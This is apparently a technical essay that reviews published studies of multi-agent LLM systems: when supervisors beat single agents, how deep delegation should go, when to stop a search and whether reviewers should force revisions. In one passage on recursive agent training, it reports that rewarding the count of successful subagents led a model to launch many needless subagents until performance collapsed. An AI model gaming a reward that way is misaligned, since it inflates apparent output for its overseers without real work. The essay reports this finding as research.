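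The study's "error amplification" factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused during a run. They are 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, but they don't count wrong answers, so the gap doesn't show that a supervisor stops most errors from spreading. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of only 1.2, and centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for their other measures, the factor had no significant effect on success, either alone or in combination with the number of tools, and a modest effect in combination with the single-agent score.

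A supervisor seemed to reduce one kind of mistake, in which agents left out information they had already established. This happened in 8.3% of cases in centralised teams, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents.

The evidence against using teams on tasks with many tools is weaker. Dividing a budget among several agents could plausibly leave each one less room to work out how to use sixteen tools, but on WorkBench, which has sixteen, the decentralised team did 5.6% better than the single agent. Centralised teams did 19% worse on Terminal-Bench, which has only two. The supporting coefficient, for efficiency multiplied by the number of tools, is no longer significant when the test allows for the six benchmarks (p = 0.205). Its negative sign also weakens the case, because it implies that an efficient design such as the single agent loses some of its advantage as tools increase. A long tool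 list is a reason to check what each worker needs, but a weak reason to avoid a team.

### What a supervisor fails to pass on

*An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns* (Agha and Miqdad, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, tested agent designs on a task that is hard to divide. Each design had to write unit tests, short programs that check whether code behaves correctly, for 30 Python problems. Every design ran three times with Claude Sonnet 4. In the sequential design, a planner passed its output directly to the agent that wrote the tests, while in the hierarchy a supervisor relayed work between an analyst and a writer.

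| | Single agent | Sequential | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 81.1% | 92.2% | 54.4% |
| Mean cost per task | $0.083 | $0.089 | $0.308 |
| Median time | 35 s | 42 s | 142 s |
| Median turns | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The hierarchy cost 3.7 times as much as the single agent and succeeded far less often. The sequential design also had specialised roles and did best, so the roles were not the cause. Agha and Miqdad read the interaction records for 22 tasks per design and found that one agent's analysis improved another's tests in 18 of the sequential runs and 12 of the hierarchical ones. In 10 of the hierarchical runs, the supervisor failed to pass the analyst's reasoning to the writer and then kept redelegating the work without progress.

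The writer needs the analyst's findings on each branch of the code, which a supervisor's summary can easily omit. If each hand-off had a 95% chance of preserving everything the next agent needed, and nothing restored what was lost, a run of ten hand-offs would preserve everything only about 60% of the time. The hierarchy also had failures that had little to do with testing skill. Of its 41 failures, 12 were syntax errors and 11 were a kind of corrupted output that appeared only with delegation. The single agent had neither problem.

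The sequential result also counts against a strict reading of the 45% threshold. Adding a planner raised the success rate by 11 points over a single agent that already succeeded 81% of the time, at almost the same cost. Routing everything through a supervisor failed, but even that might improve with better instructions, since Agha and Miqdad did not optimise the prompts for each design. Their results also come from one model and one benchmark. Before giving up on the team, a designer who sees this kind of failure could let the writer read the analyst's full output.

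### When checking produces the gain

Some hierarchies do well on tasks that don't divide into obvious parts. *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) organizes agents like a company. Three managers plan the work, a drafter and a reviewer produce an answer with a specialist's help if needed, and two final agents put the answer in the required form and check the format. The paper compares this team with a single agent and with a flat team, whose agents work as equals. The scores below are for GPT-5 mini.

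| | Single agent | Flat team | Hierarchy | Hierarchy's tokens relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (combining facts from several paragraphs) | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 | 4.1 times |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 4.5 times |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions on a passage, some unanswerable) | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 | 7.1 times |

The paper's headline result is that the hierarchy scored 103% higher than the flat team with 75% fewer tokens, on SQuAD 2.0 with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The hierarchy also more than doubled the score of a single agent, but it used almost eight times as many tokens as that agent. On MuSR, the flat team beat the hierarchy with both of the other models.

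The SQuAD gain probably comes more from checking than from dividing the work. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, and the single agent never declined to answer one. The hierarchy, which chose its own level of review, declined between 19% and 37% of these, depending on the model. The scoring also counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, so an agent can raise its score by trimming the answer to the expected form, without understanding the passage any better. A useful comparison would be a single agent with the same format instructions and explicit permission to decline. A version of the hierarchy with tight limits used 1,554 tokens per question with GPT-5 mini instead of 3,245, and Wang and colleagues found that such limits changed the SQuAD scores relatively little.

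Checking also explains most of the supervisor's advantage in a much larger test. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing*, Kulkarni and Kulkarni (2026) compared four designs that extract 25 facts, such as revenue or board size, from 10,000 US company filings. These facts are mostly independent, which should suit a team. The results below are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate of the five models tested. F1 combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of true values found, and a perfect score is 1.

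| | F1 per field | Filings with every field right | Cost per filing | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential pipeline | 0.903 | 64.8% | $0.187 | 39 s |
| Parallel workers, then a merge | 0.914 | 67.2% | $0.221 | 21 s |
| Supervised team | 0.929 | 71.8% | $0.261 | 46 s |
| Review loop | 0.943 | 75.8% | $0.430 | 74 s |

The supervisor in this system sends fields back to be retried when a worker reports low confidence. When Kulkarni and Kulkarni switched these retries off, the supervised team's F1 fell to 0.908, barely above the sequential pipeline's. About four fifths of the team's advantage over the pipeline therefore came from retrying doubtful fields, which an ordinary program could also handle. The parallel design benefited most directly from the task's independent parts. It was slightly more accurate than the pipeline, took little more than half the time, and used no supervisor.

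The review loop was the most accurate design at normal volumes, but also the most sensitive to time limits. At 100,000 filings a day on the same computers, queues built up and timeouts cut its corrections short. Its F1 fell to 0.871, the lowest of the four, while the supervised team fell to 0.891 and the parallel design became the best at 0.898. The ranking of designs can therefore change as the workload grows, even on the same task.

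Kulkarni and Kulkarni did not test a single agent, so their benchmark can't show whether any of these teams was necessary. Their summary figures for a supervised team with caching, cheaper models for easy fields and adaptive retries also don't match their results. They report that this team recovers 89% of the review loop's gain at 1.15 times the pipeline's cost. By their own results, it recovers about 53% of the gain (an F1 of 0.924) and costs $0.148 per filing, 21% less than the pipeline, so it is still both more accurate and cheaper.

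### Stronger models and the single-agent baseline

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent on a task can depend on which model they use. *Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 102 data-analysis tasks from published research. In its system, a planning model designs a workflow of several agents for each task, and the agents then carry it out. A supervisor instead chooses each next step, but the division of labour is the same.

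| | Single agent | Workflow of several agents | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 18.6% | $0.56 to $1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8% | 31.3% | $1.46 to $2.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.2% | 32.4% | $0.05 to $0.38 |

The two weak single agents improved a lot, while the strong one lost almost six points and its cost rose more than sevenfold. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse even though it started below 45%, which also suggests that the threshold isn't a sharp boundary. When the planner could revise the workflow up to ten times, DeepSeek's success rate reached 43.1%, but each task cost $1.70, 34 times as much as with the single agent.

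The gains for the weak models are probably overstated. Every agent had to install its own software. In the benchmark's original tests, where the software was already installed, GPT-4o alone scored 22.6%, higher than the workflow's 18.6%, though the 22.6% is the best of three attempts. The workflows also came from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o, while the single agents had only the task description. Legrand and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the software setup from that of dividing the work.

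Better models do not always make teams less useful, though. Kim and colleagues reran their web-search benchmark with three models released after those in their main study. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The model with the best single-agent score gained least, which is consistent with the threshold. But the two Gemini models gained about 40% in relative terms, compared with an average of 9% for the best team design on the same benchmark in the main study. Choosing the best of four teams for each model after seeing the scores exaggerates the gains, but newer models may also be better at dividing work and combining the results.

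Current models are stronger still, so a designer shouldn't treat 45% as a fixed limit or rely on a published single-agent score. It is safer to retest the single agent whenever the model changes, because an upgrade can make an existing supervisor unnecessary. The test needs a large enough sample, since a measured success rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points with 30 examples and still about 10 with 100.

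## How deep to search and how fine-grained the results become

A designer can make a pipeline search further by adding a level of delegation or letting the same agents run longer. Both produce more text, but only some of it will be new and correct. In published tests, one level of delegation often improved results. A second or third level helped less often, mainly when a strong model handled very large comparisons or when the model had been trained to delegate. In other cases, the extra levels tended to add cost and sometimes lowered the score. A sensible default is to start with one level and go further only if the last addition produced enough valid results to justify its cost.

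### A measure that padding cannot inflate

Measuring the granularity of a list means counting its distinct valid items and recording how detailed each one is. An item is valid if a verifier or someone who knows the subject accepts it. Two items are distinct if they would lead to different actions. "Seal worn by dry running" and "seal damaged by lack of water" call for the same repair and precaution, so they count as one item.

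The designer should fix the scale of detail before seeing any output. For the pump, level 1 could name a part, level 2 how it fails and level 3 why. If a list contains both "seal leaks" and "seal leaks because the ring hardened", only the more detailed entry counts. Otherwise an agent could lengthen its list by adding a more general version of every entry.

The number of extra tokens used to produce a finer list, divided by the number of extra valid items, gives the tokens used per extra valid item. In this invented example, a two-agent loop and a deeper team analyse the same pump, and all valid items are at level 3.

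| | Loop | Deeper team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 75,000 | 300,000 | 225,000 |
| Entries in the list | 12 | 40 | 28 |
| Distinct valid items | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Tokens per entry | 6,250 | 7,500 | 8,036 |
| Tokens per valid item | 7,500 | 13,636 | 18,750 |

Each of the twelve extra items takes 18,750 tokens, two and a half times as many as each of the first ten. This increase looks smaller in the team's average of about 13,600 tokens per item, and most of it disappears if raw entries are counted, because 18 of the team's 40 entries are duplicates or mistakes.

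At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, 18,750 tokens cost between 4 and 19 cents. Checking the results can cost far more, so token prices alone can understate the cost of deeper search. If an engineer paid $60 an hour spends five minutes on each entry, checking the 28 extra entries costs $140, or almost $12 per extra valid item.

Counting items makes sense when the goal is coverage. If only the best answer matters, as with a hypothesis or a proof, it makes more sense to compare the best result of each run.

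### Where a second or third level helped

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested four depth limits on the same tasks. Their method keeps a long text out of the model's context window. A program stores the text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a model on each piece and combines the results. With a depth limit of 0, the code cannot call a model. With a limit of 1, it can call plain models, and with a higher limit, it can call models that have their own Python sessions and can delegate again.

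The table gives scores out of 100. In the GPT-5 runs, the smaller GPT-5 mini handled the delegated calls.

| | Limit 0 | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, comparing pairs of entries | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, labelling and counting entries | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, questions on 1,000 documents | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, questions on a code repository | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
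| Qwen3-Coder, comparing pairs of entries | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, labelling and counting entries | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions on 1,000 documents | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions on a code repository | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

GPT-5 improved at every level on the pairs task, where the work grows with the square of the text's length. Raising the limit from 1 to 3 added 18 points and increased the average cost per question from $0.33 to only $0.39. However, the task has just 20 questions, so each added level gained the equivalent of one and a half to three correct answers. On the counting and document tasks, most of GPT-5's gain came with the first level.

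Qwen3-Coder lost almost half its score on the counting task when the depth limit rose from 1 to 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute its losses to faulty code. It makes more syntax errors than GPT-5, and each further level adds agents that write code and can fail in the same way. But it gained 23 points from a second level on the document questions, so a model's error rate doesn't determine on every task whether another level helps. The depth settings are upper limits, so a model with a limit of 3 may well delegate only once.

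In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) used two other models to repeat two of the original tests, the counting task and an easier task of finding a single phrase in a long text. Adding a second level never raised the score.

| | Model alone | Limit 1 | Limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, labelling and counting | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, labelling and counting | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
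| DeepSeek-V3.2, finding a phrase | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, finding a phrase | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Each setting had one run of 20 questions, so DeepSeek's drop from 42.1 to 33.7 amounts to less than two questions. The delay is much harder to attribute to chance. On average, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find a phrase on its own, 89 seconds with one level and 345 seconds with two. Its token use fell slightly between one level and two, and Wang found runs in which the model repeatedly made new calls to recheck answers it already had. In another run, the question asked for "magic numbers" hidden in the text, but DeepSeek gave the magic numbers from nuclear physics.

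DeepSeek's apparent 42-point gain from the first level may reflect formatting more than reasoning. According to Wang's notes, the model on its own had found the answers in an early run but scored zero because it explained them at length instead of using the required format.

### Depth with a fixed number of agents

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests full coding agents with tools, and varies the number of agents as well as the depth. The next table gives scores on a set of everyday tasks, with the number of tokens read, in millions, in brackets. All runs used DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

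| Maximum number of agents | Depth limit 1 | Depth limit 2 | Depth limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5 (165) | | |
| 3 | 69.3 (172) | 67.9 (205) | |
| 4 | 71.8 (185) | 66.4 (261) | 63.2 (272) |
| 5 | 67.3 (239) | 58.3 (272) | 58.8 (270) |
| 6 | 64.0 (352) | 60.2 (360) | 56.8 (371) |

At depth 1, allowing a fourth agent raised the score by 2.5 points and used 13 million more tokens. Allowing a fifth lowered it by 4.5 points and used another 54 million. On a second benchmark, which grades research reports, four agents at depth 1 were again the best setting, but adding a second level lowered the score by only 0.4 points.

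Yuan and colleagues link the peak at four agents to the structure of the tasks. They looked for "bridge" dependencies, which are links between steps whose removal would split the work into two unconnected parts. The everyday tasks averaged 2.8 bridges, and removing three bridges leaves four parts. A designer who has already marked a task's dependencies can count the parts in the same way to get a first guess at the number of workers.

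With a cap of four agents, adding a second level turns a worker into a manager and leaves fewer agents to do the work. The results therefore show that depth is a poor use of a fixed number of agents, but they are weaker evidence about trees that gain workers as they deepen. However, six agents at depth 2 still scored well below four at depth 1.

### Models trained to delegate

Most models haven't been trained to manage copies of themselves. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen models to delegate through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model repeats tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned rewards. Each agent in the tree earned a reward for completing its own part.

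Their main test was a crafting game similar to PlanCraft, where Kim and colleagues' agent teams did badly, but its tasks are longer. A PlanCraft wall took three turns, whereas the hardest recipes in this game need intermediate items nested seven to nine levels deep. Many of those items don't depend on one another, and 84% of the delegated tasks ran in parallel.

The delegating agent made 88% of the hard recipes, compared with 20% for a single agent trained on the same tasks. Gandhi and colleagues then gave the single agent 25 attempts at each recipe and counted the recipe as made if any attempt worked. It reached only 48% while using about twice as many steps as the delegating agent, so more computation can't explain the whole gain. The comparison favours the single agent, because in practice someone would have to work out which of the 25 attempts had succeeded.

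On the hard recipes that both agents solved, delegation cut the average time from 180 seconds to 73 and total tokens from 8.6 million to 1.2 million. But at Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices with perfect caching, the delegating agent would cost more, at about $1.30 per recipe compared with about $1.10 for the single agent. Almost all of the single agent's tokens came from rereading its history, which a good cache makes cheap, and the delegating agent wrote nearly three times as many tokens.

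Delegation required far more tokens and time on web research questions, where each search depends on the answer to the previous one. It raised the success rate from 24% to 40% on 50 questions. But on questions that both agents solved, the delegating agent used 28 times as many tokens as the single agent and took about 18 times as long. Only 1.6% of its delegated tasks ran in parallel. On an easy email search, the single agent had caught up with the delegating agent by the end of training.

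The trained agents did not always use all the depth they were allowed. In a test on very long transcripts, nearly all successful runs delegated once, although the limit allowed two levels. In the crafting game, the agents delegated more deeply for deeper recipes. A generous depth limit may therefore be harmless for a model that has learned when to delegate, but this is much less certain for an untrained model.

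One of the training experiments also shows how padding arises. Gandhi and colleagues gave an agent a bonus for the number of its subagents that succeeded, rather than the share. The model began launching many subagents on easy and unnecessary tasks, and its success rate collapsed after about 40 training steps. A pipeline tuned to produce longer lists could go wrong in the same way.

Products and frameworks often allow several levels by default, but that isn't evidence that the extra levels help. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) give every subagent an isolated workspace and the same tools, planning step and ability to delegate as its parent, with a default depth limit of 3. Using GPT-5, their system scored 81.4% on 199 questions about long texts, compared with 71.8% for a Codex agent on the same model. Because the comparison is between two different systems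 rather than two depth limits, the higher score doesn't show that three levels work better than one. The paper also doesn't measure tokens or time for the GPT-5 runs, so it is unknown how much of either each additional correct answer required.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves that a system with a fixed number of levels can solve only problems that a single agent could also solve by managing its own context, for example by summarising as it goes. More levels extend the range of solvable problems only if the number of levels can grow with the problem. The theorem covers only what is solvable in principle, so two or three levels may still make a real system faster or more accurate.

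### Longer runs at the same depth

Google's Co-Scientist is the best-known case for spending more computation on a supervised team. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor that allocates resources to agents developing research hypotheses. One agent generates hypotheses, a reflection agent reviews them, a ranking agent compares them in a tournament, and an evolution agent improves them. Other agents judge how closely hypotheses are related and draw general lessons from the tournament.

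Gottweis and colleagues divided runs on 203 research goals into ten equal slices of time. They rated the hypotheses in each slice with Elo, a chess rating system in which a player's rating rises with each win. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten kept rising, with no sign of levelling off.

The weakness of this result is that the ratings came from Co-Scientist's own tournament, so hypotheses could gain Elo partly by becoming more like those the ranking agent tends to score highly. Human experts rated Co-Scientist above the other AI systems for novelty and impact on 11 problems, and laboratory tests supported some of its proposals, including drug candidates for leukaemia. These checks compare systems or test selected ideas, so they can't confirm that the later slices were better than the earlier ones. On a subset of 15 goals, Co-Scientist eventually overtook all the single models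 in Elo, although Gottweis and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive with far less computation.

Longer runs look much less rewarding when the score comes from an answer key. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave agents the research questions of three published papers and withheld the findings, which they had divided into 33 parts in advance. Their system, Station, has six agents that choose their own research directions and each respond once per "tick". Station recovered an average of 61.2% of the findings across the papers after 100 ticks and 62.7% after 300.

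At the midpoints of the reported token ranges, the first 100 ticks took roughly 460,000 output tokens per recovered finding, and the next 200 took roughly 29 million per additional finding. The second figure is very uncertain because the gain in findings is smaller than the normal variation between runs. The answer key also excludes discoveries that the original papers lacked. Still, a designer who wanted only the findings in the answer key could have stopped after 100 ticks and recovered almost as many.

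Station also shows that agents can abandon a line of work too soon. Its supervisor assigns no tasks and may not suggest directions, but it holds each agent to its chosen direction for at least 60 ticks. Every 50 ticks, each agent also reflects in a separate step on whether its work matters and whether to continue. When Du and Chung removed both mechanisms on one of the three tasks, recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, about two findings out of eleven. The agents switched direction sooner, and the largest losses were among findings that build on earlier ones.

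The test removed both mechanisms at once, so it can't separate the supervisor's effect from that of reflection. GPT-5.5 wrote all the reflections, even for agents that otherwise ran on Gemini or Claude, so removing them also took away a second model's feedback for those agents. The result supports making agents persist with a direction, but it has little bearing on supervisors that route work between agents.

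A long search is easier to justify when a verifier can check the result. For example, if a program can check every step of a proof, a failed attempt wastes tokens but can't be mistaken for a success.

### More reflection with the same tools

Extra reviewing can also add little. *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (Zhang, Chen and Feng, 2026) compared three ways of listing the datasets mentioned in up to 50 machine learning papers. All three used the same small model and could save at most five records per paper.

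| | Records | Papers with at least one record |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 158 | 42 |
| Agent with rule-based reflection | 165 | 43 |
| The same agent with model-based reflection added | 168 | 43 |

The increase from 158 to 165 reflects several changes at once, including retries, a memory of earlier papers and rules that score each result. The increase from 165 to 168 isolates model-based reflection, in which the language model also comments on each result. The second agent found seven records that the first had missed but missed four that the first had found, for a net gain of three. With only one run per design, that gain could easily be chance, and without an answer key, some of the added records may be wrong.

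The two agents shared a log of 50,189 lines, about seven times as long as the workflow's 7,084. If each agent wrote half of it, a single agent run produced about 3.5 times as many lines as the workflow. Log lines are a poor substitute for token counts, which the study does not report, so the number of tokens used per additional record is unknown.

Two of the logged cases suggest why reflection added so little. In one, the agent found no datasets in a theoretical paper on decision processes, gave itself a low score and tried twice more without success, though the paper may not have used any datasets. In the other, model-based reflection correctly identified that the agent had relied on a truncated introduction and recommended reading the experiments section, but the agent couldn't do so because it had no tool for fetching a particular section.

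The lists also differed more than their totals suggest. The workflow and the agent with model-based reflection shared 138 records, while 20 appeared only in the workflow's list and 30 only in the agent's. Merging the two lists would give 188 records, a larger gain than either kind of reflection produced. A comparison of a deeper run with a shallow one should therefore count the items lost as well as those gained.

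### When to stop

The yield of the most recent work is a better guide to stopping than the average for the whole run. For a list, the rule has four steps:

1. Split the budget into equal blocks of tokens, small enough that wasting one or two is acceptable.
2. After each block, count the valid items that are new to the list and meet the chosen level of detail.
3. Divide the cost of the block, including the time spent checking it, by that count.
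4. Stop when two blocks in a row cost more per item than an item is worth, or find nothing.

Suppose the invented 300,000-token run consists of four blocks of 75,000 tokens, which find 10, 7, 4 and 1 new valid items. The tokens used per new item rise from 7,500 to about 10,700, then 18,750, then 75,000. If the designer's limit is 30,000 tokens per item, the fourth block exceeds it and the run is allowed one more block. The average for the whole run, about 13,600, is still below the limit, so checking only the average would have missed the decline. Waiting for a second poor block makes it less likely that one unlucky block ends the run, and it also gives agents some of the persistence that helped in Station.

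This works only if the pipeline counts valid items accurately. If the generator judges its own items, it may accept the padding that the measure is meant to exclude, so a verifier or a separate critic is safer. A person can also check a sample of each block to estimate how many accepted items are valid.

The designer should also test depth before deployment, because the number of calls multiplies with every level. The designer can run the same sample of tasks with depth limits of 1 and 2, then divide the extra cost by the net gain in valid items. During a run, the supervisor can apply the rule to each branch separately. If the motor worker's last block found six new failures and the seal worker's found none, only the motor branch should get another level.

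When the goal is a single best answer, the stopping rule uses a comparison instead of the count. A judge outside the pipeline compares the best result from the latest block with the best earlier one, without knowing which is newer. The run stops after two blocks without a clear improvement, and merely softening the wording doesn't qualify as an improvement.

Comparing two separate runs also gives an estimate of how many items remain to be found. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Here, the same method estimates the total number of items by multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of shared items. For the dataset records, 158 × 168 / 138 gives about 192, barely more than the 188 in the merged list. The estimate is probably too low, because two runs of the same model tend to miss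 the same items. It still suggests that a third run with the same model and tools would add few records, and that the money would be better spent on a tool that can read the experiments section.

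## Whether a reviewer should be able to force revisions

Extra review uses tokens and can make good work worse, so a designer has to decide whether the generator must revise when a reviewer objects. Forced revision is easiest to justify when first drafts are often wrong or when a verifier can confirm the fault. If the drafts are already good and nothing can confirm the reviewer's objection, another round may introduce more errors than it fixes.

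### Three ways to handle an objection

Suppose the critic of the pump list objects that "delivers no water" is a consequence of other failures. In a comment-only design, the system records the objection and continues. If the critic can send work back, the generator has to revise the list. In a verifier-triggered design, the generator revises only after a failed check, such as a schema validator finding an entry without a cause, so the critic's objection would not lead to a revision.

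| | Comment only | Power to send work back | Triggered by a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a revision | Nothing, unless the generator chooses to revise | The reviewer's judgement | A failed check |
| Rounds of revision | None in a single pass | Up to a cap, two to four in the experiments below | As many as the check needs, up to a cap |
| What ends the run | The last worker finishes | The reviewer approves, or the run reaches its cap | The check passes, or the run reaches its cap |

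According to Huang and Zhou, loops that end on a judgement of quality usually finish within one or two reviews in production. A loop that ends only when the output passes a verifier's check could run indefinitely, because the generator may never produce such output.

### A test of the power to reject

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested this power directly at Leiden University. Two kinds of team each wrote a business report on each of 43 gaming laptops, 86 reports in total, using product specifications and customer reviews. Both teams had a manager and four workers (a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a critic), and the workers had the same prompts in both. For each laptop, both teams used the same model in each role, drawn from a pool of five that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

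In the flat team, the manager passed work forward and could only comment on it. Each worker acted once, and the run ended after the critic's turn. In the managed team, the manager could, up to twice per run, reject any worker's output and say what to fix. The run ended when the critic approved the report or the manager stopped it.

The five models then scored every report from 1 to 5. Utility covers recommendations, root causes and strategic depth, and clarity covers structure, coherence and conciseness.

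| Average per report | Flat team | Managed team |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Clarity | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time | 210 s | 282 s |

The managed team used 51.5% more tokens, took 34.3% longer and used 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". The flat team scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on utility (p = 0.009) and 0.34 higher on clarity (p = 0.030), though both gaps are less than a tenth of a point. Strategic depth and root causes each account for about half of the utility gap, but only the difference in strategic depth is statistically significant. Conciseness accounts for most of the clarity gap.

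### What changed between drafts

Agachan and colleagues recovered every draft from the managed runs. The first drafts were statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's reports in hedging, length and variety of vocabulary, so the difference in hedging arose during revision. In the 31 runs where the writer revised the report, it mostly kept its analysis and softened the claims. The second draft had about two more hedging words per 1,000 and was 38 words longer. In the median revision, 88% of the new draft's words came from the old one in the same order.

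The judges scored only the final reports, so the evidence that quality fell during revision is less direct than the evidence on hedging. More hedging isn't necessarily a fault, because some laptops had as few as five reviews, and counting hedging words can't separate justified caution from evasion.

Reports scored 0.14 points lower on clarity for each revision the manager requested. But the manager chose which work to return, so weak drafts may have received more requests. The figure falls to 0.07 without three runs in which the cap blocked a third request. In the 11 runs where the manager sent nothing back, the managed team scored slightly higher than the flat team, but the difference was not significant.

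The five model judges agreed poorly on absolute scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.08 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All five still favoured the flat team on utility, and that result holds whichever judge is left out. The clarity result is weaker, because leaving out any one of three of the five judges makes it non-significant. Two people also compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written them. They preferred the flat team's report in 21 of their 39 clear choices, but one rater preferred it in 14 of 20 pairs and the other in only 7 of 19.

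The experiment covers one short task and one manager prompt. It compares forced revision with no revision, so it doesn't test a writer that can read the critic's comments and decide what to change. In the flat team, no agent revised the report after the critic reviewed it, so a designer who copied that team could probably drop the critic and save its tokens.

### When another round lowers accuracy

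For answers that are either right or wrong, simple arithmetic shows when a revision helps. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the round. The round corrects a share a of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. It therefore gains (1 − p)a and loses pb:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)a − pb

The change is negative when p is greater than a/(a + b). If a round corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, the threshold is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The next table applies those rates to 100 answers.

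| Right at the start | Corrected in round 1 | Spoiled in round 1 | Right after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 6 | 66 | 69.6 | 71.8 |
| 90 | 3 | 9 | 84 | 80.4 | 78.2 |

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) derives this threshold for agents that debate an answer, and the same algebra applies to a generator and a critic. If the rates stay constant, each round closes the same fraction of the gap between accuracy and the threshold (40% in the table). More rounds therefore help when accuracy starts below the threshold, though by less each time. When accuracy starts above it, each round lowers accuracy, so the best number of rounds is zero.

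The rates depend on the models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that DeepSeek corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and gained almost nothing afterwards, while the older GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% after three rounds. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and slips are easier to fix than a wrong approach. A better generator can therefore raise p and lower a, which both make another round less useful. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that the risk is greatest for reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly, because a small rate of harm then applies to many right answers.

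In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) measured both rates on 500 arithmetic problems. One model solved each problem alone and then again after reading another model's worked solution.

| | Llama 3.2, reading Mistral's solutions | Mistral, reading Llama 3.2's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 | 263 of 327 |
| Right answers spoiled | 114 of 419 | 10 of 173 |
| Threshold from these rates | 59% | 93% |
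| Accuracy before | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Accuracy after | 67.4% | 85.2% |

The two rates determine the direction of the change by arithmetic, so these results illustrate the threshold but are not independent evidence for it. Rates from one sample may not apply to the next. Reitich found that a single pair of rates can predict badly when the mix of easy and hard tasks changes. The rates can also change with what the reviser reads. On programming tasks, the number of working programs that revision broke rose from 28 to 100, out of 357, when the reviser also read material from a second model.

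A verifier helps by rejecting harmful changes. Suppose the pipeline keeps a revision only if a check accepts it, and the check accepts 90% of corrections but only 10% of changes that spoil a right answer. The effective rates of correcting and spoiling answers become 0.27 and 0.01, and the threshold rises from 75% to 96%. In older GPT-4 results that Reitich reanalyses, unaided revision lowered the model's score from 191 to 183 out of 200 maths problems. When an answer key ensured that GPT-4 revised only wrong answers, its score rose from 191 to 195. A deployed system has no answer key, so a real verifier would usually help less.

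Without a verifier, a pipeline can still limit the damage from bad revisions by keeping old drafts. In *CyberCorrect* (2026), simple retrying made the output worse in 22.7% of corrections, compared with 8.2% for a system that stopped when progress stalled, detected when revisions went back and forth, and restored an earlier version after a bad change.

### Critics that help weak answers

*HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) tested a critic on 50 open-ended questions about single-cell biology. An agent analysed experimental data and wrote an answer, and the critic reviewed either the initial plan or the finished analysis. A model judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the published findings. The scores are averages over three runs.

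| | No critic | Critic on the finished analysis | Critic on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 2.40 | 1.92 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | 1.85 | 1.73 | 1.56 |

The late critic raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 15%, closing well over half the gap to the 2.58 that Claude Sonnet 4 scored without a critic. The paper's headline gain of 22% comes from a single run. A late critic slightly lowered Qwen3's score, and reviewing the plan lowered the scores of both GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.

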